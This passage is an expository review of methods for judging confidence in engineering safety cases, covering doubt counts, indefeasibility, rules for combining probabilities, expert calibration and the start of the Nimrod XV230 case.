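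An example from Goodenough and colleagues' 2015 report, which Graydon reproduces, shows how much the support for a claim can differ between two results with the same score. The claim is that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence, which requires 4,603 successful tests. Goodenough and colleagues split the tests into batches of 4,100 and 503, each with its own doubt about whether a failure will occur. By the nuclear test-count formula, success in the larger batch alone supports about 98% confidence in the claim, while success in the smaller batch alone supports about 40%. Either result scores 1 out of 2 because it removes one of the two doubts.

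The score also depends on who looked for doubts and how they divided up the ones they found. Graydon cites another example from the institute's team, in which the same gap in test coverage gives 1 out of 2 or 3 out of 4, depending on whether the analyst counts routes through the program or blocks of code. If a careless reviewer thinks of one doubt and removes it, the score is 1 out of 1. If a better reviewer then finds three more, the score drops to 1 out of 4, although the system is the same and people understand it better.

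Goodenough and colleagues know about these problems. They warn against comparing scores directly and advise readers to focus on the remaining doubts. They also expect developers to leave out trivial doubts, as they would leave trivial hazards out of a safety case. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. The counts might be good enough in practice if most doubts were about equally important, but he found no study that had tested this.

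Others have interpreted the same scores differently. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to convert the counts into probability curves. Under this proposal, 8 out of 10 deserves more confidence than 4 out of 5 because someone has found and removed more doubts. A reader following Goodenough's advice would notice that 8 out of 10 leaves two doubts, while 4 out of 5 leaves only one.

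The original version of the score avoided some of these difficulties. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen ordered tests by how likely they were to expose a false hypothesis, and each test repeated all the earlier ones under a new condition. A hypothesis that passed four tests had therefore survived everything that a similar one with three passes had, and more. Cohen treated the result as a ranking, so nobody could add two scores or compare hypotheses from different fields. Graydon thinks safety assessors could rank similar steps this way if they agreed on an order for the doubts. But such a ranking could not grade a whole safety case, because a safety case contains many different kinds of step.

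### A claim that no credible information would overturn

Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification for a decision to be *indefeasible* instead of scoring the doubts about it. Under Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and assessing safety cases, this means that assessors have considered possible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined and deliberately accepted them. Developers can also use this standard to decide when to stop work, which they cannot do from a score of 4 out of 6 or a probability of 95% alone.

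Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, examine indefeasible confidence from four perspectives: logic, probability, challenge and the risks that remain. Logic comes first because a flaw in it can make the other results worthless.

Assessors first ask whether the subclaims, if true, would prove the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer steps that meet this standard, because a step that only suggests its conclusion contains what they call an "anonymous doubt". For example, a computer that passed its tests may still be unreliable if the oracle that judged the results was wrong, the tests were unrealistic, or they were run on the wrong program. Adding sideclaims that rule out these problems replaces the vague doubt with specific ones that people can investigate.

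An author should also distinguish "something measured", such as 4,603 successful tests, from "something useful", such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000. The useful claim may still be in doubt even when the measurement is not. Assessors accept the useful claim only if the evidence has enough weight, which they can judge with a rough likelihood ratio.

People start challenging a safety case while the developers are still building it, because those who want to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Anyone who suspects a problem attaches a defeater to the relevant part of the diagram. At first they may write only that something seems wrong. Investigation then refutes the defeater, leads the developers to change the argument or the system, or ends in a decision to accept it. The developers keep refuted defeaters on file so that a later reviewer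 with the same worry can see the answer.

Until somebody resolves a defeater, the software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop marks the affected claim, and every claim that rests on it, as "unsupported" rather than false. If the sensors turn out to be inaccurate, for instance, the errors may be small enough that the reactor still shuts down in time, but the safety case no longer supports that conclusion. The marks let an engineer see how much of a safety case depends on one open question.

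Probabilities, which are optional, come only after the argument has passed these checks.

Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 differ more in emphasis than in substance. Supporters of eliminative argumentation try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue directly that it is safe. But they concede that most safety cases include a step that covers each hazard in turn, and nobody can be certain that the list of hazards is complete, so at that step even a positive argument shows only that nobody knows of a way for the system to be unsafe.

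### Four grades of remaining doubt

Some doubts remain however thoroughly they are investigated. A designer may build a system to withstand two faults because experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby decide which doubts can stay by considering how likely each is to be justified and how much harm would follow if it were. They compare the resulting risk with a threshold of concern and use four grades.

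| Grade | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt poses a risk above the threshold | Developers must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Assessors must examine the combined effect |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is small and mild enough to stay below the threshold | The group may remain |
| Negligible | Even all the doubts of this kind together stay below the threshold | They may remain |

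Static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it, shows why a separate grade for groups of doubts is necessary. The tool may raise warnings that it cannot resolve, and a person who has to decide whether each is a false alarm can make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such judgements might be acceptable but 100 might not. Each overlooked bug might cause a failure only rarely, but together they could cause failures too often. The number of doubts therefore matters, but only among doubts of similar kind and severity, which is how this scheme avoids Graydon's objection.

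The doubts can concern whether a step has left something out, whether the evidence is reliable, or whether sound reasoning applies to the system in question. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the last kind most strictly. They do not allow anyone to classify a suspicion that a step is wrong as residual, because its consequences could be serious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a further category for advanced AI, covering doubts about outside events that the developer cannot control.

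The grades are more numerical than they look, because an expert has to roughly estimate a likelihood and a consequence to place a doubt below the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the consequences of an overlooked warning from static analysis are very hard to determine, and for now they rely on "best-efforts expert review". Hawkins and colleagues also need someone to judge that counter-evidence is "sufficiently unlikely" to exist. Both methods still depend on expert judgement, although they avoid writing down a probability that the expert could not defend.

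Indefeasibility has a similar limit. Assessors must be confident that no credible doubt is missing, and they could be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues say that nobody will ever identify every defeater, partly because people may use a system in ways its designers never imagined. The standard also depends on honest effort, because a company that doesn't want to find doubts can produce a short list and call its case indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby write that Boeing did not follow the letter or spirit of established safety requirements on the 737 MAX, and they conclude that methods like theirs cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

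### Searching for doubts with language models

If the result depends on who looks for doubts, adding more searchers should help, and researchers have begun to use language models to search. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a tool for managing safety cases, names three research groups that have used such models to identify defeaters. One project, described in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), used an OpenAI model on cases written in eliminative argumentation notation.

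Gohar and Lutz (2024) tried the idea on two systems in *CoDefeater*. The language models found known defeaters and also produced feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. The known defeaters make a fair test because there is a list to check against. The unforeseen ones are more valuable to a safety team, but no list shows how many the models missed. Two systems are also too few to show how well the approach works in general. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these results probably understate what a search could find now.

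Automated search makes a count of doubts even less meaningful as a score. A model can suggest hundreds of doubts in minutes, many of them trivial or overlapping, so the count would depend on how long the model ran. Engineers would still have to do most of the work, which is sorting the suggestions by severity and investigating the serious ones.

A model might also take over thinking that people need to do. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good cases *because* they struggle or *despite* struggling. If engineers come to understand their system through the struggle, a team that leaves the search for doubts to a model could list more doubts but understand them less well. Bloomfield expects that engineers will have to justify using AI for now, and may later have to justify not using it.

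### Making a decision from a list of doubts

A record of doubts gives a decision-maker something to act on. A regulator who reads that nobody has validated the simulator for coolant leaks can ask for that work, forbid operation in the affected conditions, or accept the gap and take responsibility for it. An outside expert can dispute that one entry without proposing a different figure for the whole case. If a leak later occurs at another plant, the operator knows which claim to re-examine.

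Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish by signing a "sentencing statement" that declares whether the system is adequately safe, or that the case is too weak to tell. Assessors also confirm that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts, and have identified what evidence could prove the claims wrong. Someone could supply a probability without doing any of this, after reading only a summary.

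Some researchers think that a record of doubts should replace probabilities. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) favours indefeasible arguments because there is no objective way to assign the subjective probabilities that a calculation would need. It suggests that assessors judge directly whether the knowledge behind a claim is objective, relevant and sufficient.

But a list of doubts cannot support every decision. Suppose two designs for the shutdown computer both have acceptable safety cases, but one leaves three manageable doubts about the test oracle and the other leaves five about the sensors. The lists don't show which design is safer, or whether the operator would reduce the risk more by spending a million pounds on further tests or on a second review of the code. To answer such questions, someone has to estimate how likely each doubt is to be justified and how bad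 the consequences would be, on a scale that allows comparison.

The plant-wide risk calculation poses the same problem. A 1% doubt about a claim can outweigh the risk the claim describes, but "manageable" has no agreed value to put into the formula. If experts set the threshold of concern too high, a doubt they classed as manageable could contribute most of the plant's risk without anyone noticing.

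Bloomfield and Rushby keep probabilities in their method partly for these reasons. They consider them most useful for less critical systems, where a developer may reasonably accept lower confidence in return for less work, and for comparing the strength of different cases for the same system. They attach little importance to the absolute values.

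## Whether confidence in separate claims can be combined into confidence in the whole

The evidence in a safety case usually supports subclaims several steps below the top claim. An assessor who wants a single confidence figure for the whole case therefore has to start with confidence in the lowest subclaims and use it to estimate confidence in the claims above them, one step at a time.

Safety researchers disagree about how to combine confidence in separate claims and about whether to trust the result. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven rules for combining it. When they apply the rules to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, confidence in the parent claim ranges from 55% under the most cautious rule to 99.7% under the most generous. The remaining doubt is 45% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, a 150-fold difference.

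### Seven rules and their assumptions

The table lists the rules from lowest result to highest. The conditional chain needs two extra judgements, here 0.89 and 0.95, and the weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | The parent needs every subclaim; their doubts may be related in any way |
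| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | The parent needs every subclaim; the subclaims are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The parent needs every subclaim; assessors judge each one as if the earlier ones were true |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | The subclaims cover separate, equally important parts of the parent |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | The subclaims cover separate parts of unequal importance |
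| Maximum | Largest of the three | 0.9 | The strongest subclaim already removes every doubt that the others remove |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Each subclaim supports the whole parent; their doubts are independent |

(The printed calculation for the weighted average swaps 0.85 and 0.8, which would give 0.86. The printed result of 0.865 is correct.)

Suppose the parent claim is that the shutdown computer works, and the subclaims are that the sensors are accurate (90%), the program is correct (85%) and the signal arrives in time (80%). The computer works only if all three are true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 61.2%.

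Adding up the doubts gives the worst case, in which no two subclaims are ever false together. In the best case the doubts overlap completely, and the sensors and the program fail only when the signal does too. Confidence in the parent is then 80%, the same as in the weakest subclaim. The true figure must lie between 55% and 80%, depending on how much the doubts overlap.

The conditional chain gives an exact answer if assessors can judge each subclaim assuming the earlier ones are true. It suits processes in which each step follows from the last, such as the AI safety case example in which an operator has to detect an attack, revise the safety case and then withdraw the system.

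The product of doubts applies instead when several lines of evidence support the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%. This is correct only if whatever might make the testing wrong would not also make the static analysis wrong. If static analysis removes only doubts that testing has already removed, the maximum rule applies and confidence stays at 95%.

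Bloomfield and Rushby note that the independence assumption can cause the largest errors when confidence is low. If two lines of evidence each give 49% confidence, multiplying their doubts leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%. At high confidence the possible error looks small because 99.5% and 95% are close, but the corresponding doubts, 0.5% and 5%, differ tenfold.

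The two averages are for a claim that divides into separate parts. In another example from the same report, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Assessors have 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three corresponding subclaims. Confidence in the parent is then:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

### Why the sideclaim multiplies the result

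The subclaims support the parent only if the sideclaim is also true. In the hazard example, the sideclaim is that the three parts do not overlap and leave nothing out. The chance that the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true is:

P(subclaims, given the sideclaim) × P(sideclaim)

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the sideclaim usually won't affect confidence in the subclaims, so the first term is the combined figure from the table's rules. With 99% confidence in the sideclaim, the 90.5% becomes 89.6%. Assessors can include a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. For example, 80% confidence in a subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and 95% in the inference give 68.4%.

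Multiplying in this way assigns the parent claim zero confidence if the sideclaim is false, which can be too harsh. In the example of unreachable code, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are sufficiently different and independent. If confidence in that is 90%, the 99.5% falls to just under 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a second method adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and adding a second method should not reduce confidence merely because it might overlap with the first. If the two overlap completely, the assessor still has 95% from testing, so overall confidence should be at least 90% × 99.5% + 10% × 95%, or about 99%.

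The lower figure makes more sense as the chance that this particular argument works. The claim may be more likely than that to be true, because it can be true even if the argument fails.

### Rival ways to represent confidence

Some researchers think a single probability is the wrong starting point because it doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. An assessor might give a claim 50% because nobody has looked for evidence, or because strong evidence points both ways.

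Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two by letting an assessor leave some weight uncommitted. Suppose an engineer observes a traffic light through a noisy sensor and assigns a weight of 0.6 to red, 0.1 to green and 0.3 to "any colour". Belief in red is 0.6. Its plausibility is 0.9, which is one minus the belief that the light is some other colour. The gap of 0.3 between them measures how much the engineer doesn't know.

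To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up the rest. For example, a fault analysis might give a claim 0.7 for, 0.1 against and 0.2 undecided, and testing might give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The combinations that favour the claim add up to 0.66, and the contradictory ones add up to 0.19. Discarding the contradictory ones leaves a total of 0.81, and dividing 0.66 by that total gives a belief in the claim of about 0.81. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to this rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are unsettled. They also think such methods try to do too much at once, because a single calculation has to handle objections, check the logic and measure the strength of the argument.

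Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from similar ideas, describes an opinion with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 favourable observations, uncertainty falls to 0.02.

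*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to give every part of an argument diagram a numerical meaning. Each claim and item of evidence gets an opinion. Each link gets two, one for how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one for how far to believe it if the premise is false. The person writing the argument then chooses an operation for each step, depending on whether the parent claim needs all of its subclaims, needs only one of them, or has several sources of evidence for the same point.

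In one worked example, the top claim needs two subclaims, with beliefs of 0.82 and 0.85. The top claim ends up with a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even if all the evidence were certain, belief in the top claim would be only 0.86, because every link in the argument adds a little uncertainty. Confidence in the top claim therefore falls as the argument gets longer, even when the evidence is perfect, which seems right if each step is doubtful.

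Most of these operations require independent evidence. Herd and colleagues admit that the evidence in real arguments is often not independent, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of shared evidence to future work.

A Bayesian network built by hand can represent shared causes of error. Several researchers have tried to avoid that work by generating the network from the argument diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the diagram doesn't contain the necessary information. It shows that a claim about the program and a claim about the test oracle both support the parent claim, but not that the same mistake in the specification could make both false. An automatically generated network therefore has the complexity of a Bayesian network but lacks its main advantage, the ability to represent shared causes of error.

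Diemert and Weber (2025) avoid exact numbers in Certus, a small programming language in which users describe their confidence with words such as "low" or "high". Each word corresponds to a fuzzy set, a range with blurred edges. "High" might fully cover 0.6 to 0.8 and apply to a lesser degree down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. Diemert and Weber hope this will prevent misunderstandings such as reading 93% confidence as a 7% chance that the system will fail.

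Certus has no universal rule for combining claims. Users write a rule for each step, and anyone can read it. In an example about adaptive cruise control, one rule caps confidence at "high" when the only evidence is an inspection of the source code. Another rule covers a claim with two subclaims: that the cruise control behaves well within its known scope, and that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second subclaim is at least "high", the parent claim gets the same grade as the first subclaim. Otherwise, it gets the lower of the two subclaims' grades.

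Readable rules are easier to criticise. This one gives the parent "very high" confidence when the first subclaim has "very high" confidence and the second only "high", even though an unknown interaction could make the system unsafe. Certus also has a built-in rule that averages grades, which would combine "certain" and "zero" into "medium". That makes no sense if the parent needs both subclaims. Diemert and Weber say studies are still needed to show whether the language produces trustworthy results.

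### What NASA researchers found in 12 methods

The most thorough criticism of these calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined 12 methods from 15 papers. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' example, then changed some inputs to see whether the output still made sense.

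Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the methods. The other three had no worked example they could use. When they altered the examples, they kept the inventors' structure and weights wherever possible, so a defender cannot easily say that they misapplied the methods.

**Averaging can hide a bad subclaim among good ones.** One Dempster–Shafer method averages the results for different hazards. Graydon and Holloway tested it on a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence that the system deals with each hazard, the method gave a belief of 0.801 that it deals with all of them. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the proof for one hazard, which made the proof almost worthless. The overall belief fell only to 0.765. In another version, operating experience showed that a hazard was occurring far more often than the safety case allowed, and the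 belief was still 0.777. All three safety cases were acceptable by the method's own standard.

An automatically built Bayesian network had the same problem. It assessed an aircraft system that depended on a pitot probe, which measures airspeed. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that engineers had seen the probe fail more often than the safety case allowed, confidence in the top claim fell only from "high" to "medium".

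**The result can depend on how the author divides up the hazards.** Graydon and Holloway took the case with the worthless proof and merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief in the top claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have mistakenly divided the total by 21 when only three hazards remain. The correct average is 0.555, which weakens their claim that the method would now reject the safety case. That is still a large drop for a change in wording.

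Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the objection with simpler numbers. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

**A critical assumption can have almost no effect on the result.** Another Bayesian network includes confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced this from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. (Bloomfield and Rushby quote the lower input as 0.01%.) Someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete should not be 86% sure that the system is safe. The drop was small because a table of probabilities in the network, which the network's inventors had called "very arbitrary", let an incomplete list reduce confidence in the top claim by only about 4%.

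**Small doubts about separate claims can also greatly reduce confidence in the whole.** One method multiplies belief across hazards. In a test with 20 hazards, assessors were certain that the system dealt with four of them, had "very high" confidence about 13 and "high" confidence about three. The method gave "very low" confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same grade to a case with almost no evidence about one of the hazards, so no pass mark would let the first case pass and make the second fail.

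Combining claims can also lose information. One network calculates safety from separate descriptions of how often failures happen and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same set of frequencies and severities. In one system the most common failures were the mildest, and in the other they were the most severe. The second system had about a million times the risk of the first, but the network gave both the same result.

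### How well the reply stands up

Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these criticisms of other methods but argue that their own method avoids them. Their main defence is that the calculation comes last in Assurance 2.0, after the logical check. By then, assessors would have rejected any subclaim with very low confidence, so nobody would calculate an average that hides the problem.

This deals with the extreme examples. It is less convincing for subclaims that are weak but not hopeless, because Bloomfield and Rushby give no figure below which assessors must reject a subclaim. Their examples include subclaims at 80%. If a parent claim needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true, and 19 are at 99% and one is at 80%, the average is 98%, but confidence in the parent cannot be more than 80%. If 80% is enough to pass the logical check, the average still hides the weak subclaim.

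Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence helps assessors notice subclaims that are true "but with less certainty than others". It helps only if assessors look at the separate figures, not just the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the jump from 72.5% to 90.9% when subclaims are divided up contrived. They say that an argument usually has natural divisions, and that confidence would change if the author chose different ones. For example, if someone split a test campaign into ten parts, each part would provide less evidence and deserve less confidence than the whole.

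Unlike with evidence, confidence in each narrow claim has to be at least as high as confidence in the broad one, because a system that deals with a broad hazard must also deal with each of the ten narrower hazards within it. For ten independent narrow claims to give 95% confidence in the broad claim, each would need about 99.5%. Averaging those ten with the remaining subclaim at 50% gives 95%, so raising the ten to a realistic level makes the average more misleading.

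Weights solve this particular problem. If the broad hazard had half the weight, its ten parts should share that half. With 95% confidence in each part, the weighted average stays at 72.5% however many parts there are. Bloomfield and Rushby's method allows such weights, but it also includes the plain average, which is open to the objection. In every example Graydon and Holloway found that had several hazards and stated weights, the weights were equal.

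The reply is strongest on the hazard list. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in that sideclaim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, they get 89.9% for the top claim if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%. If there is almost no confidence in the list, the result is close to zero. That is too low as a probability of safety, because engineers can distrust a hazard list without knowing that the system is unsafe, but it correctly indicates that the argument has established almost nothing.

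### When an average is legitimate

If a parent claim needs every one of its subclaims, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them, because the parent is false whenever that subclaim is false. With subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the limit is 80%. The sum of doubts, the product and the conditional chain all stay within this limit. The other four rules give more than 80%, so they can only be right for parent claims that do not need every subclaim.

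A weighted average is right when exactly one of several situations will occur and each subclaim covers one of them. Suppose the next demand on the shutdown computer has a 50% chance of being a pump failure, a 30% chance of being a pressure fault and a 20% chance of being a coolant leak. An assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident, respectively, that the computer can handle them. The assessor's confidence that it will handle the next demand is then the weighted average, 86.5%.

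If the claim is that the computer can handle all three kinds of demand, the same figures give at most 80% confidence, or 61.2% if the three subclaims are independent. This claim is usually the more important one, because all three kinds may well occur over the life of the plant. Writing only "the computer is safe" leaves it unclear which of the two calculations applies.

The same ambiguity affects the example with two hazards, where the weighted average was 90.5% although one subclaim had only 80%. That figure is valid for a single occasion if the weights are the chances that each situation will arise, but it is too high for the claim that the system can deal with every situation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the weights as shares of the concerns or risks, so the average measures how much of the total concern the evidence has removed. This is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't the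 probability that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby also average where the subclaims are clearly not alternatives. In an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests, they are 99% confident in the specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the oracle, and they report the average, 96%, for the parent claim. The average doesn't justify that figure, because the argument works only if all three subclaims are true, and the chance of that is at most 92%, or about 88% if they are independent. 96% might still be a reasonable level of confidence in the program, since it could be correct even if the oracle is bad. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores how the subclaims depend on one another, and they use a Bayesian network to get a more accurate answer.

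They no longer recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both methods give very low figures near the top of a large argument. Those figures are often correct. If 20 independent subclaims each have 95% confidence, the chance that all are true is 36%, and an assessor who finds that implausible may be underestimating how quickly small doubts add up. But the subclaims may share their doubts. If one questionable assumption accounts for all the doubt in all 20, confidence in the parent claim is 95%, whereas adding the 20 doubts of 5% gives a confidence of zero.

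When nobody knows how the doubts are related, an assessor can report the whole range. For 20 subclaims at 95% confidence each, that range is 0% to 95%, which is nearly uninformative. At 99.9% each, the range is only 98% to 99.9%. The choice between these rules therefore matters much less when confidence in every subclaim is high, though the remaining doubt can still differ by a factor of 20 (0.1% versus 2%).

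### What evidence would settle the dispute

Some of the dispute can be settled without evidence. If a parent claim needs all its subclaims to be true, it is a mistake to assign it more confidence than its weakest subclaim, whatever experts think. Once the relationship between the subclaims is known, arithmetic also determines which rule for combining them is right. Researchers lack evidence about how doubts are related in real safety cases and whether typical assessors would choose the right rule.

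Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test a method on people. In one, 31 master's students judged simple arguments, and the researchers compared their answers with the method's results. On average, the two differed by about one grade on a verbal scale, roughly as much as the students' own answers changed when they judged the same argument again. But the researchers had used the students' answers to tune the method. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, which doesn't show that it works.

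Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test a method. Researchers could check whether different people who apply it to the same argument get similar results. They could ask several teams to write safety cases for the same system and see whether the method gives similar confidence in each. They could also compare past confidence figures with later accidents. This last test would be the most convincing, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

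Less critical software would provide results sooner. Assessors could record their confidence in the subclaims and the parent claim before release, and researchers could later check which were true. In 100 cases like the one with subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the product rule predicts about 61 true parent claims and the weighted average about 87, a difference that would be obvious. With three subclaims at 99% each, the predictions are 97 and 99, and researchers would need several hundred cases to tell them apart. The same records would show how often subclaims turn out false together, which assessors need to know to choose a rule. All of this assumes that assessors who say they are 90% sure of a subclaim are right about nine times in ten.

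## Whether assessors judge confidence well

Safety assessors rarely find out whether they are right as often as their stated confidence implies, because the systems they assess seldom fail and few companies check later which claims were true. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from interviews with people who work on safety cases, tests of experts in other fields, and a detailed inquiry into one safety case that was badly wrong.

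### How practitioners gain confidence

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, most often in the car industry, and 13 were from North America. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the group may not be typical.

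All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and five had checked step by step whether each set of subclaims in an argument supported its parent claim. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Another 13 knew of such methods but had tried them only on small practice examples, if at all.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only one had a clearly positive one. Some did not know whether the methods work, and thought a number with no basis in reality would be worse than none, because people are used to trusting numbers in engineering. Others doubted that anyone could reliably turn a detailed judgement into a figure. One imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe with 86% confidence and then having to prove it. Ten found the results of such methods hard to interpret.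 It isn't obvious, for example, whether a result of 0.82 is enough to put a system into service, or whether 0.87 would be.

The effort also discourages people. A large safety case can have about 500 nodes, and one Bayesian method needs two numbers for each, so somebody has to choose and defend about 1,000 numbers.

Eleven of the 13 critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system, so their opinions are weak evidence about how well the methods work. But the implausible results Graydon and Holloway got from such methods suggest that the critics' main worry is justified.

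The interviews are more encouraging about recorded doubts. One participant's organisation had already written a safety case for each release of its product when it began to look for defeaters. It found about 25 problems it had missed, around 12 of which it could not easily fix. However, participants complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking. One participant also thought the industry relied too heavily on review, the one method that everybody used.

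Seventeen of the 19 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but only six had used the results to support a decision to put a system into service. Explaining the state of a safety case to managers and other stakeholders was a more common use.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues had found similar concerns when they interviewed nine practitioners and researchers for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). The nine rated the difficulty of capturing uncertainty, trust and confidence as at least moderately important, though they considered the size of safety cases a bigger problem. Some also worried that manufacturers might overlook or omit aspects of safety. Neither study compared anyone's confidence with what later turned out to be true.

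### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Nuclear engineers often have to rely on expert judgement about severe accidents, because so few have happened. For its NUREG-1150 risk study in the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked panels of experts how such accidents might develop at five American plants. The experts received training in probability and discussed the evidence, then gave their judgements individually. A formal procedure like this lets readers trace each figure to a person and a reason, but does not show that the figure is right.

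Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that also tests the experts. They answer the questions of interest along with other questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, the true value should fall outside the range about twice. If it falls outside ten times, the expert is overconfident.

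Cooke gives each expert one score for how well the expert's ranges match the true values and another for how narrow the ranges are. Without the second score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The two scores are multiplied to give the expert's weight in the combined answer. An expert whose ranges match the true values too poorly gets no weight.

In the 1990s, the US regulator and the European Commission used test questions of this kind in a joint study of what would happen to radioactive material that escaped from a plant. Analysts could check the judgements of the eight experts on the panel on how a cloud spreads through the air against field experiments, in which researchers had released harmless gases and measured where the gases went.

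The best test of the method is *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), in which Abigail Colson and Cooke compared his weights with equal weights in 33 studies from many fields. Cooke's weights did better in 32 studies when they set and tested the weights on the same questions. For a fairer comparison, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and Cooke's weights had the better overall score in 26 studies.

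The improvement came from narrower ranges, but the equally weighted answers matched the true values better on the questions held back for testing. A company planning a budget might accept slightly less reliable ranges if they were half as wide, but a safety assessor should be more reluctant, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the dangerous values.

Good results on such questions may well not carry over to rare failures. The test questions are about things people can measure, such as how far a gas spreads. A safety case may require different skills, such as judging whether a list of hazards is complete or whether an oracle would miss a failure. Nobody could score the 12 experts in Bloomfield and colleagues' experiment, for example, because the true failure rate was unknown.

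There are also too few questions to test high confidence. An assessor who says "99% sure" about claims that are true only 95% of the time is wrong five times as often as stated, but would still have a 36% chance of being right about 20 independent claims in a row. By the nuclear test-count formula, it would take 299 claims without a mistake, a record few assessors will ever have, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of an assessor's claims are wrong.

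Weighting also cannot correct a mistake that every expert makes. Before the loss of the Nimrod, all the organisations that worked on its safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe.

### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. According to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

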